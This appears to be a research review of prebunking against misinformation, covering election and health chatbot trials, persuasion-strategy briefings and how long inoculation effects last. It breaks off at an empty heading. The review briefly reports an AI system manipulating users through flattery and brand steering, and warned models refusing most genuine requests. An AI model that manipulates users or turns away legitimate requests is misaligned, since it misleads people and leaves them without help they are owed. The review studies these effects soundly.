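Linegar and colleagues predicted that the chatbot would work better than the articles, but the estimates for belief in rumours favoured the articles. In one analysis, the articles lowered belief in the rumour by 0.61 points and the chatbot lowered it by 0.27. The chatbot did raise confidence in the national vote count by 0.16 points, compared with no rise for the articles.

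Neither difference was statistically significant, though the one for rumours came close. Only 624 people were in the article groups, because the researchers had designed the trial mainly to measure the chatbot's effect precisely. The trial could therefore have detected a large difference between the formats but not a small one. Even so, the results make it unlikely that the chatbot was much better than the articles at reducing belief in rumours.

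The same team has stronger evidence on AI-written articles from a separate experiment with 4,293 voters, which involved no chatbot. Savat (2026), in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*, reports that belief in a rumour rose by 0.43 points on a 10-point scale among people who read a neutral text and then an article promoting the rumour. Belief fell slightly among people who read an AI-written prebunking article first instead. The benefit was smaller a week later.

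An article therefore looks like the better choice on current evidence for a rumour that experts have already identified. It costs less to deliver, and someone can check the exact wording before anyone reads it. A chatbot may be more useful for answering questions that the article doesn't cover, but the trial didn't measure that separately.

### Did resistance spread, or did doubt?

People also became less likely to believe rumours they had not discussed with the chatbot. For example, someone whose chatbot had refuted claims about non-citizens became less likely to believe rumours about dead people on the voter rolls. Linegar and colleagues conclude that prebunking built broader resistance to election misinformation. McGuire's experiments gave mixed results on the similar question of whether refuting some objections to a belief also protects people against other objections.

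The published effect is probably too large, however, because the scale seems to be twice as long as described. In the simplest model in the paper's appendix, a placebo participant's later score is 0.893 times the first score plus about 1.21. The average placebo score rose by 0.166. These figures fit together only if the average started at about 9.8:

(1.21 − 0.166) ÷ (1 − 0.893) ≈ 9.8

On a scale from 0 to 10, that would mean almost everyone fully believed the rumours on the other topic, yet people rated the rumours on their own topic only 4.7 on average. Each topic had two rumours, so the score may be the sum of two ratings, with a maximum of 20. If so, prebunking lowered belief by about 0.24 points per rumour at first and 0.22 after the election. The effect would still be real, but at first it would be no larger than the effect on the rumour people had discussed.

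The effect may have spread from one topic to the other for at least three reasons. People may have learned something general about how election rumours mislead, which is closest to the researchers' interpretation. They may instead have learned facts that applied to both topics, since both concern ineligible voters and the chatbot could draw on general information about election security. For instance, a fact about how officials check registrations could count against both a story about non-citizens and one about dead voters. Finally, people may just have become more doubtful about any claim that something had gone wrong in an election.

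The trial can't distinguish the last explanation from the first two because it included no matching true claims, such as an auditor's correct report that a county sent 300 voters the wrong ballot. When researchers added more true posts to tests of *Bad News*, players doubted those too.

People who received prebunking had slightly more confidence in the national vote count. This is evidence against the idea that prebunking causes general distrust, because people who had become suspicious of everything should have trusted the count less. The rise was largest, at 0.25 points, among Republicans, who had the least confidence to begin with.

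The effect on confidence was less robust than the effect on rumours. In an unplanned analysis of the 37% of participants who passed both attention checks, the effect on confidence was no longer significant, whereas the effects on rumours hardly changed. People's confidence that officials would count their own ballot, or the ballots in their county, did not change significantly either.

Greater confidence in elections also doesn't show that people are better at telling true claims from false ones. The chatbot gave people reasons to trust elections, so it may only have made them more likely to believe reassuring claims and less likely to believe critical ones, whether true or false. That would raise confidence and reduce belief in rumours without improving discernment. To check for this, a trial would need to include true claims that reflect badly on elections, such as the auditor's report.

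The disappearance of the confidence effect after the election is harder to interpret. People tend to trust an election more when their side wins, which political scientists call the winner effect. Between the second and third surveys, Republicans' confidence rose by about one point relative to that of otherwise similar Democrats. A benefit of 0.16 points would be hard to detect against a change that large, so the benefit may have faded or become too small to measure.

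### Debating a chatbot about health

Szabó and colleagues tested their debating chatbot, Forty, as part of a web-based system called MindFort. They recruited 65 people online and analysed data from the 61 who passed an attention check. Each person completed four lessons, on binge drinking, dental hygiene, protecting nature, and exercise and mental health.

Each lesson started with a true claim that the researchers expected people to accept. Participants rated how certain they were of it on a 15-point scale, prepared in one of four ways, and rated it again. They then read a persuasive five-paragraph essay attacking the claim, which misused citations to support its errors, and gave a final rating. The four kinds of preparation were:

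- reading an essay that supported the claim, for at least three minutes
- writing a refutation of four misconceptions, using outside sources but not AI
- debating the same misconceptions with Forty
- no preparation, as a control

Each participant received all four preparations, each on a different topic, and the researchers varied which preparation went with which topic. This within-subject design let them compare people with themselves, which helps when some people are much easier to persuade than others.

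Forty appeared to believe each misconception at first, then encouraged the participant to find evidence against it. When one person asked for links to sources, Forty replied that searching for them would be better practice. In a conversation about whether brushing damages teeth, another participant said it depended on the toothpaste. Forty asked how they could check, and the participant reported that some whitening toothpastes contain abrasives that can harm enamel. Forty praised the research but added that regular brushing was still important. This reply was useful because it accepted a true detail without accepting the misconception that the detail partly supported.

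The table shows the average changes in certainty.

| Preparation | During preparation | After the attack | Over the whole lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | −2.18 | −2.23 |
| Reading | +0.29 | −1.80 | −0.54 |
| Writing | −0.34 | −1.62 | −1.64 |
| Debating Forty | +0.24 | −0.50 | −1.35 |

In the middle column, people lost only half a point of certainty after debating the chatbot, compared with more than two points after no preparation. That difference was statistically significant, but the differences between the chatbot and the other two methods were not. A test of all four conditions together also showed no significant difference.

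Szabó and colleagues then adjusted for how easily each person was persuaded, by comparing the change after each kind of preparation with the same person's change in the control lesson. After this adjustment, the chatbot did significantly better than both reading and writing. But the adjustment should make no difference in a paired comparison. If someone's certainty fell by 3 points in the control lesson, 2 after reading and 1 after the chatbot debate, the adjusted benefit is 1 point for reading and 2 for the debate. The gap is 1 point with or without the adjustment. The stronger result must come from something else, such as which extreme scores the researchers removed or a test that ignored the pairing.

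Removing extreme scores seems to have affected the results a lot, judging by the last column of the table. In the chatbot group, certainty rose by 0.24 points and then fell by 0.50, which should leave people 0.26 points below where they started, but the reported change over the whole lesson is −1.35. People who had only read an essay ended closest to their original certainty, though none of the pairwise differences in that column was significant.

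A further analysis that allowed for differences between people and between topics found no significant benefit from any of the three methods. It estimated that debating Forty reduced the loss of certainty by 0.32 points compared with no preparation, with a standard error of 0.38, which is consistent with a modest benefit, no benefit or slight harm. The attack on exercise and mental health lowered certainty much more than the one on dental hygiene. The study had 61 people and four topics, so each combination of topic and preparation had only about 15 people.

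The attack also came straight after the preparation. The control group didn't talk to a chatbot at all, so Szabó and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of refuting misconceptions from that of an engaging conversation. They also think Forty's two roles may have conflicted, because a chatbot that is obviously trying to help is not much of a threat. One participant complained that it "seemed to change its position".

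### Why holding on to a true belief is not enough

The MindFort trial has the opposite problem to the election trial, because people rated only true claims. It provides some evidence against the simplest kind of general distrust, in which debating misconceptions makes people doubt everything. If that happened, certainty should have fallen before the attack, but it rose slightly after the chatbot debate. It fell after the writing task, and the difference between the two changes was significant. However, one participant reported losing "a little confidence in my belief", so the process can unsettle people.

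However, participants had just spent several minutes defending the claims they rated, so their ratings don't show how they would judge a true claim they hadn't discussed, such as new advice from a doctor about a different illness.

Resisting the essay also doesn't show that a participant judged it well. In each lesson, the participant's starting belief was supposed to be right and the essay wrong, so holding firm was always the correct response. Someone who had become suspicious of any essay that challenged their views would have scored as well as someone who had spotted its errors. The researchers could have distinguished the two by including a few common misconceptions as starting beliefs, followed by sound essays that would change a discerning person's mind but not a stubborn one's. The limitation goes back to McGuire, who wanted to know how people defend beliefs, not how they find out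 which ones are true.

### Has anyone tested a chatbot that teaches techniques?

No published trial seems to have used a chatbot to teach manipulation techniques and then asked people to rate both true and false claims, though one may exist in this fast-moving field. Several studies come close to this design.

The fact-checking chatbot in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* led people through a way of checking photographs instead of a set of techniques. In a trial of about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore, those who used it scored 0.097 standard deviations higher immediately afterwards than a control group that saw unrelated news. People who received only links or a written explanation did not score significantly higher than the control group.

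The researchers call this score discernment, but it may not measure that. People rated how truthful and how fake each item was, both from 1 to 5. For false items, the researchers reversed the "truthful" rating and averaged it with the "fake" rating. For true items, they reversed the "fake" rating instead. As they point out, nobody can get a high score just by rating every claim as accurate, but a person might get one by rating every claim as fake. The paper describes all six items as fake news, and its main results do not separate true items from false ones. If all six were false, a person who called everything completely fake would get a perfect 5. If one were true, that person would still average 4.3.

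*AI Watchdog* taught people about manipulation techniques that chatbots themselves can use, such as flattery or favouring a particular brand. In its experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI system that sometimes tried to steer them. Some read a briefing on these techniques first, and others received warnings during the conversation.

Neither version of the briefing significantly reduced how often people followed manipulative recommendations. One kind of warning during the conversation did, lowering the rate from 71.7% to 53.7%. The study had only about 30 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit from the briefings. The result covers only manipulative recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the warnings also made people reject good advice.

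*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) tested conversations about verifying news over a month, so it is more relevant to whether people keep a skill. Guo and colleagues taught persuasion techniques through a written briefing rather than a chatbot, then asked people to rate 7 true and 13 false claims.

Without a direct test, it is risky to assume that chatbots that teach techniques would also raise confidence in elections. People taught techniques have to work out for themselves which claims to doubt, while a refutation identifies the claim for them.

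## Can a briefing on persuasion techniques help with unfamiliar claims without lowering belief in true ones?

A briefing on persuasion techniques may help with unfamiliar claims without lowering belief in true ones, according to a trial that Guo and colleagues ran with 749 US adults in July 2026. People who read the briefing did not judge claims significantly better on average, but they seemed to do better on unfamiliar topics and believed true claims as much as everyone else did. The trial is a better test for general distrust than the chatbot studies because people rated both true and false claims. However, they read the briefing instead of talking to a chatbot, and most of the true claims were plain statements of fact that gave readers little reason to suspect manipulation.

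### Where the list of techniques came from

Most prebunking lessons cover techniques that researchers picked themselves. Guo and colleagues instead drew theirs from ClaimReview, a database in which fact-checking organisations record the claims they check and their verdicts. The sample contained 214,646 claims in 51 languages, checked by 236 organisations between January 2019 and April 2024.

OpenAI's GPT-4o read each claim in its original language and listed up to five persuasion tactics. Two researchers merged the roughly 28,000 tactics into 48 strategies, then sorted 37 of these into 13 groups. Six groups follow the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of social influence, such as appeals to authority. Four work mainly through emotion, and three cover hiding, distorting or making up information. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of claims, and appeals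 to fear in 30%.

Guo and colleagues also measured which groups appear together:

log₂ lift = log₂(observed number of claims with both ÷ expected number)

A score of 0 means the pair is as common as expected, 1 means twice as common, and −1 means half as common. In Arabic, for example, 99 claims combined a conspiracy theory with an appeal to group identity, compared with 43 expected, which gives a score of about 1.2. In Spanish, 36 claims combined the two, compared with 53 expected, which gives a score of about −0.55.

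The limit of five tactics per claim makes many pairs look rarer than they are, because each tactic listed leaves less room for others. Guo and colleagues corrected for this in their main analysis, but the briefings used uncorrected scores. Of the 33 pairs in the briefings, 31 were of tactics that rarely appear together, and for 11 of those the pattern became much weaker after the correction. Knowing that two tactics rarely appear together also seems unlikely to help someone judge a single claim.

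### What a collection of mostly false claims can't show

Fact-checkers had rated 76.3% of the claims false or misleading, 19.4% unclear and 4.3% true. The corpus therefore shows how common each strategy is in claims that fact-checkers chose to examine, but not in ordinary true claims. Without that comparison, nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio, which measures how well a strategy distinguishes false claims from true ones.

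Some of the labels also presuppose that a claim is false or misleading. "False attribution", which GPT-4o found in 24% of claims, means citing a reputable source in support of false or misleading information. Someone reading a quotation from a health agency can't tell whether the label fits without first finding out whether the claim is true.

In *PCoT*, Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2025) had five language models look for six broad persuasion strategies in disinformation and in credible texts, using news articles and social media posts. The models found at least one strategy in 92% of the disinformation and 72% of the credible texts, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. If 20% of texts were false, finding a strategy in a text would raise the chance that it was false to only about 24%.

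Attacks on reputation and manipulative wording were more common in disinformation, but the category that includes appeals to authority was about equally common in both. Authority, the most common group in Guo and colleagues' corpus, may therefore be a poor clue to disinformation. These figures are rough because the models that labelled the strategies made mistakes. On a separate set of human-labelled articles, their F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong labels, was about 0.72 out of 1.

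### Five briefings

Guo and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of five conditions:

- no briefing
- an accuracy prompt
- the decoupling instruction alone
- strategy knowledge, which described the 13 groups, how common they were and which pairs tended to appear together or apart
- the full briefing, which combined strategy knowledge with the decoupling instruction

The decoupling instruction told people that a persuasion strategy shows "how a claim is communicated, not whether it is true". It added that true claims can also appeal to emotion or authority, and that people should treat a strategy as one signal among others.

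People who received strategy knowledge also practised on three claims. They marked the strategies they saw and got feedback on these, but not on whether the claims were true. In Leder and colleagues' experiments with *Bad News*, feedback about truth helped, but extra practice at naming techniques added no benefit.

Everyone then rated 20 claims from 1 to 7 for believability, explained each rating and said how familiar they had been with the topic. The claims concerned eight events or topics from after October 2023, including the Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore. GPT-4o had written all the false ones.

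### Average results

The table shows the average results for each group.

| Briefing | People | True claims | False claims | Discernment gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 155 | 5.08 | 3.03 | 2.05 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy prompt | 154 | 5.09 | 2.92 | 2.17 | 0.78 |
| Decoupling instruction | 155 | 5.08 | 3.12 | 1.96 | 0.76 |
| Strategy knowledge | 140 | 5.09 | 2.94 | 2.15 | 0.79 |
| Full briefing | 145 | 5.08 | 2.80 | 2.28 | 0.80 |

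The discernment gap, the main measure, was 0.23 points wider with the full briefing than with none, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .39 after correction for multiple tests). The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.58, so the trial can't rule out a slight harm, no effect or a useful gain. With about 150 people in each group, it could reliably detect only effects at least roughly twice as large as this one.

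The rise in AUC from 0.76 to 0.80 was nominally significant with three people excluded (p = .047), but not with them included (p = .20). There was good reason to exclude them, since they had entered through a leaked survey link with made-up participant IDs. Still, a result that depends on three people out of 752 is weak evidence of better judgement.

The evidence on general distrust is stronger. Before the trial, Guo and colleagues decided to treat any change in belief in true claims of up to 0.3 standard deviations, or about 0.3 points on the scale, as negligible. All four briefings stayed within that limit. The full briefing's confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.22 points to a rise of 0.22.

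This rules out an effect as large as the one in the student replications of *Bad News*, where belief in true tweets fell by about half a standard deviation, but not a fall of a tenth of a point. People who got the full briefing also believed false claims 0.23 points less than the group with no briefing, although this comparison was exploratory. If they had only become more skeptical of all claims, their belief in true ones should have fallen too.

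### Familiar and unfamiliar topics

On unfamiliar topics, the full briefing widened the discernment gap by 0.42 points (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80). On familiar topics, it widened the gap by only 0.04 points (−0.43 to 0.50). Guo and colleagues think people who lack facts about a claim rely more on how it is presented and therefore benefit more from a lesson on presentation.

The researchers had planned to test whether familiarity mattered, without predicting a direction, and the result was highly significant (p = .0004). But this test covered all five conditions together, so it doesn't show that the full briefing worked better on unfamiliar topics. The two intervals for that briefing overlap a great deal. The statistical model also allowed people to differ in how high their ratings were, but not in how well they told true from false, which can make such a result look more certain than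 it is.

People rated how familiar they were with each claim's topic after the briefing. Someone who has just decided that a claim is false might be less willing to call its topic familiar, so the briefing could have changed which claims counted as unfamiliar. Average familiarity was similar across the groups, which makes a large distortion less likely. A future trial could avoid the problem by asking about familiarity before the briefing.

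As in the tests of *Bad News*, unfamiliar true claims measure general distrust better than well-known ones do. The full briefing raised belief in unfamiliar true claims by 0.16 points, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.45, so a large fall is unlikely.

### Were the true claims too plain?

The true claims included the dates and theme ("Rebuilding Trust") of the 2024 World Economic Forum in Davos and the length of the Olympic boat parade. A few cited authorities such as the FBI, and some mentioned deaths, but they contained little emotional or dramatic language. By contrast, GPT-4o wrote roughly four fifths of the false claims with the list of strategies as a guide.

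This made the techniques much better clues in the trial than they would be on a social media feed, yet the average gain was small.

The plain wording also limits the finding that the briefing didn't lower belief in true claims. Learning to distrust appeals to fear gives a reader no reason to doubt the length of a boat parade. The trial needed true claims that do appeal to fear, such as an accurate but frightening hurricane warning, to test whether the briefing makes people reject them. Such claims would also have better tested the decoupling instruction. People who got strategy knowledge without the instruction believed the plainly worded true claims just as much, so the trial can't show whether people need it.

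Because every false claim came from GPT-4o, the results may not apply to falsehoods written by people. The trial also had no follow-up after the ratings, so it doesn't show whether any gain lasted.

### Who finished the briefing

About 85% of people assigned to either strategy briefing completed the study, compared with 92% of the others. Most of those who left did so while reading the briefing. The people who stayed may have been more patient or motivated, and they scored slightly higher on a reasoning test, though that difference was not significant.

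To see how much selective dropout could matter, Guo and colleagues removed ten people from the group with no briefing, first those with the widest discernment gaps and then those with the narrowest. The full briefing's estimated advantage ranged from 0.05 to 0.43 points. Selective dropout alone is therefore unlikely to have made a harmful briefing look helpful, but it could account for most of the average gain.

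The full briefing also added almost seven minutes to the typical session. The trial had no equally long lesson on something else, so it can't separate the effect of the content from that of extra time and effort. When explaining their ratings of false claims, people who got the full briefing named a taught strategy three times as often, but still in only 4.1% of explanations. Most either used the lesson without mentioning it or judged the claims in some other way.

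### The same briefings for language models

Guo and colleagues also gave the briefings to two small language models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered as 50 simulated Americans, whose profiles came from real people's answers to more than 500 survey questions. Each simulated person rated 240 false and 40 true claims.

The full briefing widened GPT-4o-mini's discernment gap from 0.77 to 2.06 points. The table compares the same 40 true claims with only those false claims for which each model reported having no factual basis.

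| Briefing | GPT-4o-mini: true | False | AUC | Gemini: true | False | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03 | 3.75 | 0.60 | 5.26 | 4.38 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy prompt | 3.89 | 3.65 | 0.59 | 5.11 | 3.95 | 0.70 |
| Decoupling instruction | 4.19 | 3.78 | 0.63 | 5.45 | 4.17 | 0.74 |
| Strategy knowledge | 4.20 | 2.90 | 0.77 | 4.82 | 4.38 | 0.60 |
| Full briefing | 4.69 | 3.03 | 0.78 | 5.40 | 3.44 | 0.81 |

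Strategy knowledge alone made Gemini rate true claims 0.44 points lower and left its ratings of false ones unchanged, so its discernment got worse. One possible reason is that Gemini had to name the strategies in each claim before rating it, and the full list of 48 includes precise detail and references to authority, both of which appear in a crime statistic from the FBI.

Adding the decoupling instruction reversed the damage. This fits Pennycook and colleagues' finding that a video on emotional language improved people's judgement of truth only with an accuracy prompt. The models' instruction also prompted them to consider accuracy, but it added that they should reserve scepticism for claims that were both implausible and full of persuasion strategies. Gemini's improvement may have come from this extra guidance, which the human participants did not receive.

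For GPT-4o-mini, the decoupling instruction mainly changed how the model used the rating scale. Across all 280 claims, adding the instruction to strategy knowledge raised the model's ratings of both true and false claims. Ratings rose more for true claims, which widened the discernment gap by 0.45 points, but the model got no better at ranking true claims above false ones (AUC stayed at about 0.81 or 0.82).

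The same knowledge can also make falsehoods more convincing, at least to simulated readers, and Guo and colleagues release the strategy briefings only on request.

### Other attempts to prebunk models

Modzelewski and colleagues also found that models detected disinformation better when they analysed the persuasion in a text before giving a verdict. Their average F1 score rose from 0.711 to 0.815. A simpler prompt that defined persuasion without listing any strategies achieved about 0.79, so most of the benefit didn't require a detailed list.

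The models still detected disinformation poorly in texts where they found no persuasion, with an average F1 of 0.39. Probably few of these texts were false, which tends to lower F1, but a plainly worded falsehood also contains little persuasion for this method to detect.

In a later study of prebunking for models, *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026) asked models to consider possible malicious aims, such as undermining trust in public institutions. This improved detection in English by an average of 9% over competing methods. However, F1 can rise just because a model becomes more willing to call texts false, so neither study cleanly separates discernment from response bias.

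Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Beyond Belief*, with mixed results. Three models rated both genuine information from public agencies and stories that other models wrote when asked for misleading content. The table gives the AUC for each model, with the change in c in brackets (positive means stricter).

| Message before the ratings | Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
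|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.755 | 0.672 | 0.726 |
| Short warning | 0.816 (+0.09) | 0.713 (+0.14) | 0.750 (+0.35) |
| Unrelated text | 0.679 (+0.14) | 0.671 (+0.28) | 0.710 (+0.37) |
| General instruction to be sceptical | 0.789 (0.00) | 0.672 (−0.04) | 0.821 (+1.36) |
| Warning with AI-written examples | 0.683 (+0.12) | 0.674 (+0.31) | 0.759 (+0.38) |
| Warning with fact-checked falsehoods | 0.827 (−0.02) | 0.675 (−0.28) | 0.707 (+0.04) |

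The general instruction produced the highest AUC on GPT-OSS-20B but also made that model far stricter, and it did not help Llama. Complete prebunks, which also included a refutation, hardly changed the discernment gap in Gemma and GPT-OSS-20B but narrowed it in Llama. Even unrelated text made all three models stricter, so greater strictness does not necessarily mean that a model has learned anything about misinformation.

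These scores don't measure whether the models could tell truth from falsehood. When Kanaan and colleagues checked 150 of the supposedly misleading stories, they found that 114 were true, 28 were impossible to verify, 8 were misleading and none was verifiably false. A model could lower its AUC by correctly believing a true story, so the results are weak evidence against Guo and colleagues' briefing, which also covered different material.

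Another of their experiments paired each deliberately false notice, such as a fake payment demand, with a genuine one. Five models could act on the notices using simulated tools. Compared with unrelated text, a short warning significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the models, and neither of two prebunks did better than the warning on any model. With the warning, Gemini-3.6-Flash acted on 7% of the false notices instead of 29%, but it also carried out only 48% of the genuine requests instead of 89%. General distrust of this kind makes an assistant less useful when it has to act on messages.

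### Why simulated readers can't replace people

Experiments on models can show how a prompt affects an AI system that screens claims. They are poor evidence about human readers, even when the model simulates a real person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, using the same survey that Guo and colleagues used for their simulated Americans. They invited the survey's original respondents to take part in 19 new studies and compared the people's answers with those of their simulated versions.

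Across 164 measures, the average correlation between a person's answer and the simulated one was only about 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. The simulated answers varied less than the real ones on 154 of the measures. On average, they were closer to the model's answers when it had no personal information than to the person's own. Fifty simulated people are therefore more like one model answering fifty times than fifty independent readers, so a very small p-value mainly shows that the model is consistent.

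Peng and colleagues also found that simulated people tended to show more knowledge and better reasoning than real ones. A model can apply a long list of strategies to every claim, but people can get bored, and some human participants left during the briefing.

People and simulated readers also responded differently in Guo and colleagues' experiments. The full briefing widened the discernment gap more than five times as much for GPT-4o-mini as for people, and strategy knowledge alone lowered belief in true claims only for Gemini. A designer who tested a lesson only on simulated readers would have expected a much larger benefit than people got, and could have reached opposite conclusions about general distrust depending on the model.

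## How fast does the effect fade, and does it appear outside surveys?

The effect of a prebunking game or video often shrinks within two weeks, though it can last for months if people keep taking tests that make them use the lesson. Field studies on YouTube and Instagram found that viewers were better at naming a manipulation technique, but neither measured whether they could tell true posts from false ones. None of these games or videos involved an AI system.

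### What can fade

After a lesson on false dichotomies, people may forget what a false dichotomy is, or remember but lose the motivation to look for one. If the lesson made them suspicious of everything, that suspicion may fade too, which would be good.

If a follow-up survey includes only false posts, a drop in scores could mean either that people have forgotten how to recognize manipulation techniques or that they have become less suspicious in general. The worst outcome would be for people to forget the techniques but stay suspicious, and they would still do well on such a survey.

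### *Bad News* after three months

In the first experiment in *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (Maertens and colleagues, 2021), people played either *Bad News* or *Tetris* and rated news headlines before the game, straight after it, and 1, 5 and 13 weeks later. The *Bad News* players still found false headlines less reliable after 13 weeks, and the effect had barely changed.

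In the second experiment, people rated headlines right after the game and again two months later, without the tests in between. The effect had shrunk by the second rating and was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, memorising earlier ratings did not explain the lasting effect.

The likely explanation is that each test gave people practice, because they had to recall the techniques to rate the headlines. The first two experiments recruited different people, so the difference between their results could have another cause. But Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest*, found the same pattern in two further studies, one of a video and one of a game. The effects faded quickly unless people took a test straight after the lesson, and the second study suggested that the test worked by strengthening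 memory.

This makes the three-month result a poor guide to everyday use, because people who play the game at home or see a video advertisement usually take no test afterwards.

### Texts, games and videos compared

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) ran five experiments with 11,759 people in the United States for *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. In most of the experiments, they tested a different group after each delay so that earlier tests could not act as practice.

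The table combines these results with those from the 2021 experiments. Numbers are effects in standard deviations compared with a control group. "Yes" means the effect was significant, "unclear" means it was not significant, and a dash means no result was reported.

| Lesson | What people judged | Minutes later | 1–2 weeks | About a month | 2–3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate text | How far scientists agree | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | – |
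| *Bad News*, 2025 | Reliability of misleading posts | 0.78 | 0.24 (unclear) | Unclear | – |
| *Bad News*, 2021, no tests in between | Reliability of false headlines | Yes | – | – | Unclear |
| *Bad News*, 2021, repeated tests | Reliability of false headlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Video, no earlier test | Manipulative versus neutral posts | Yes | Unclear | – | – |
| Video, test straight after | Manipulative versus neutral posts | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | – |

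The text was a fact-based prebunk of a misleading petition about climate change. People estimated the percentage of climate scientists who have concluded that humans are causing global warming. The correct answer is 97%. The average estimate fell from 84.3% to 79.5% among people who saw only the petition, and rose from 84.7% to 92.1% among those who read the text first.

However, the text also included a message about the scientific consensus. A month later, somebody could give a good answer by remembering how strong that consensus is, even if they had forgotten how the petition misleads. The result is therefore of little use for judging how long people remember a technique. Even for this text, a Bayesian analysis gave only weak evidence of an effect after 29 days.

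According to the paper's abstract, the videos' effects can last a month, but according to its discussion, they lost significance within two weeks. The difference seems to depend on whether people were tested right after watching. In the last video experiment, everyone rated ten posts immediately after the video, and the effect was still there 29 days later. The two-week limit applies to people who didn't take an immediate test.

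### Is forgetting the cause?

Maertens and colleagues propose that memory matters more than the motivation a warning creates, which inoculation theory traditionally emphasises. They gave people a 12-question test on the lesson and asked how motivated they felt to resist misinformation. People who remembered more resisted better, and memory predicted resistance more strongly than motivation did. Most of the loss of resistance came early, as in ordinary forgetting, which goes against an older idea that resistance needs a few days to build up.

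These are only correlations, and a person who pays close attention may both remember a video and rate posts carefully. The last experiment is a better test because the researchers assigned boosters at random. Nine days after a 30-second video on emotional language, people watched a booster video. One version warned them about manipulation without explaining it, and another explained the technique again without the warning or the emotional music.

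The table shows the results 29 days after the first video. Discernment means rating manipulative posts as more manipulative than neutral ones, and the discernment figures are differences in rating points from people who saw no lesson. The memory column shows extra correct answers compared with people who had no booster.

| Second video | Discernment | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (no booster) | +0.34 | – |
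| Warning only | +0.38 | 0.20 (unclear) |
| Same lesson again | +0.36 | 0.66 |
| Explanation only | +0.64 | 0.54 |

The explanation was the only booster that clearly helped. It beat no booster by 0.30 points, or about three standard errors judging by the published figures. Watching the same video again improved memory at least as much as the explanation did but hardly improved discernment, which is a problem for the memory account. The memory test covered details such as the examples in the video, so people may have remembered the video better without getting better at applying it.

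The experiment doesn't rule out a role for motivation either. The warning video didn't make people more motivated, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a warning does.

Boosters for the other formats had less certain benefits. After 29 days, the effect of the climate text was 0.48 standard deviations for people who read it twice and 0.28 for people who read it once, but the difference was not significant. A five-minute version of *Bad News* improved players' memory of the original game but had no clear effect on their ratings of misleading posts. The paper's conclusion that boosters "consistently helped to restore intervention effects" is therefore too strong.

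Many people also dropped out before the 30-day survey. The text and game experiments each lost nearly half of those due to take it, and the last video experiment lost 60%. Dropout was similar across the groups, so comparisons between them are still reasonably fair. But the people who stayed were older, with an average age of 53, compared with about 46 in the two earlier video experiments.

Dropout also makes it hard to say how much of the video's effect lasted. The immediate effect of 0.30 comes from 5,703 people, and the later one of 0.23 from the 2,220 who completed every stage. If the people who stayed had initially learned more from the video than those who dropped out, they lost more of the effect than these figures suggest.

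### Does distrust fade as well?

Very few studies have measured both discernment and response bias at several delays. The 2025 experiment on *Bad News* analysed only misleading posts. The election chatbot's effect was smaller about a week later, but that trial included no true claims. The preprint by Sun and colleagues covers three to four weeks, but the improvement it reports for that period was in control groups.

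The best available data are in *Supplemental Materials for Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, which gives ratings of real news for the first two *Bad News* experiments from 2021. The table shows how much more ratings fell from their pre-game level among *Bad News* players than among *Tetris* players, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment and delay | False news | Real news |
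|---|---|---|
| First, straight after | −0.53 | −0.43 |
| First, 1 week | −0.57 | −0.30 |
| First, 5 weeks | −0.65 | −0.43 |
| First, 13 weeks | −0.53 | −0.15 |
| Second, straight after | −0.43 | −0.27 |
| Second, 2 months | −0.15 | +0.15 |

In both experiments, the extra doubt about real news had mostly or completely disappeared by the final test. In the second, players' average rating of real news fell from 4.62 to 4.23 after the game and was back at 4.60 two months later. Their rating of false news also fell, but it regained only about half of the drop. Ideally, doubt about real news would fade faster than resistance to false news, as it did here. There was a hint of a similar pattern in the *Go Viral!* trial's one-week test.

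It is only a hint, though. Each experiment used three real news items and had no more than 60 people per group with complete data. In the first experiment, most of the change between 5 and 13 weeks came from *Tetris* players trusting real news less, not from *Bad News* players regaining trust. These averages also can't be converted into AUC or d'. They are some evidence against the fear that a single game causes lasting distrust, but they can't show whether discernment and response bias fade at different rates.

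### A test on YouTube

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five videos of about a minute and a half, each on one manipulation technique. In surveys with 5,416 people, the videos improved recognition of the techniques by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. They improved people's ability to tell trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones by less, 0.10 to 0.32 standard deviations. The manipulative posts were not necessarily false.

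The researchers then showed two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one. Within 24 hours, some viewers saw a single question about which technique, if any, a headline contained. One headline presented a false choice between better education and less street crime. The researchers compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen a video.

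The test therefore measured whether viewers could recognise a technique up to a day later, not whether they judged truth better or behaved differently. Viewers did better than the comparison group, but the effect was small (Cohen's h = 0.09), just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect that mattered. If half of the comparison group had answered correctly, an effect of 0.09 would be a rise of about 4.5 percentage points. The video on emotional language had an effect of 0.05, although it had improved recognition by 0.49 standard deviations in the survey experiment.

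Every headline in the YouTube test contained a technique, so the result also can't show whether viewers would have seen one in neutral headlines.

### A test on Instagram

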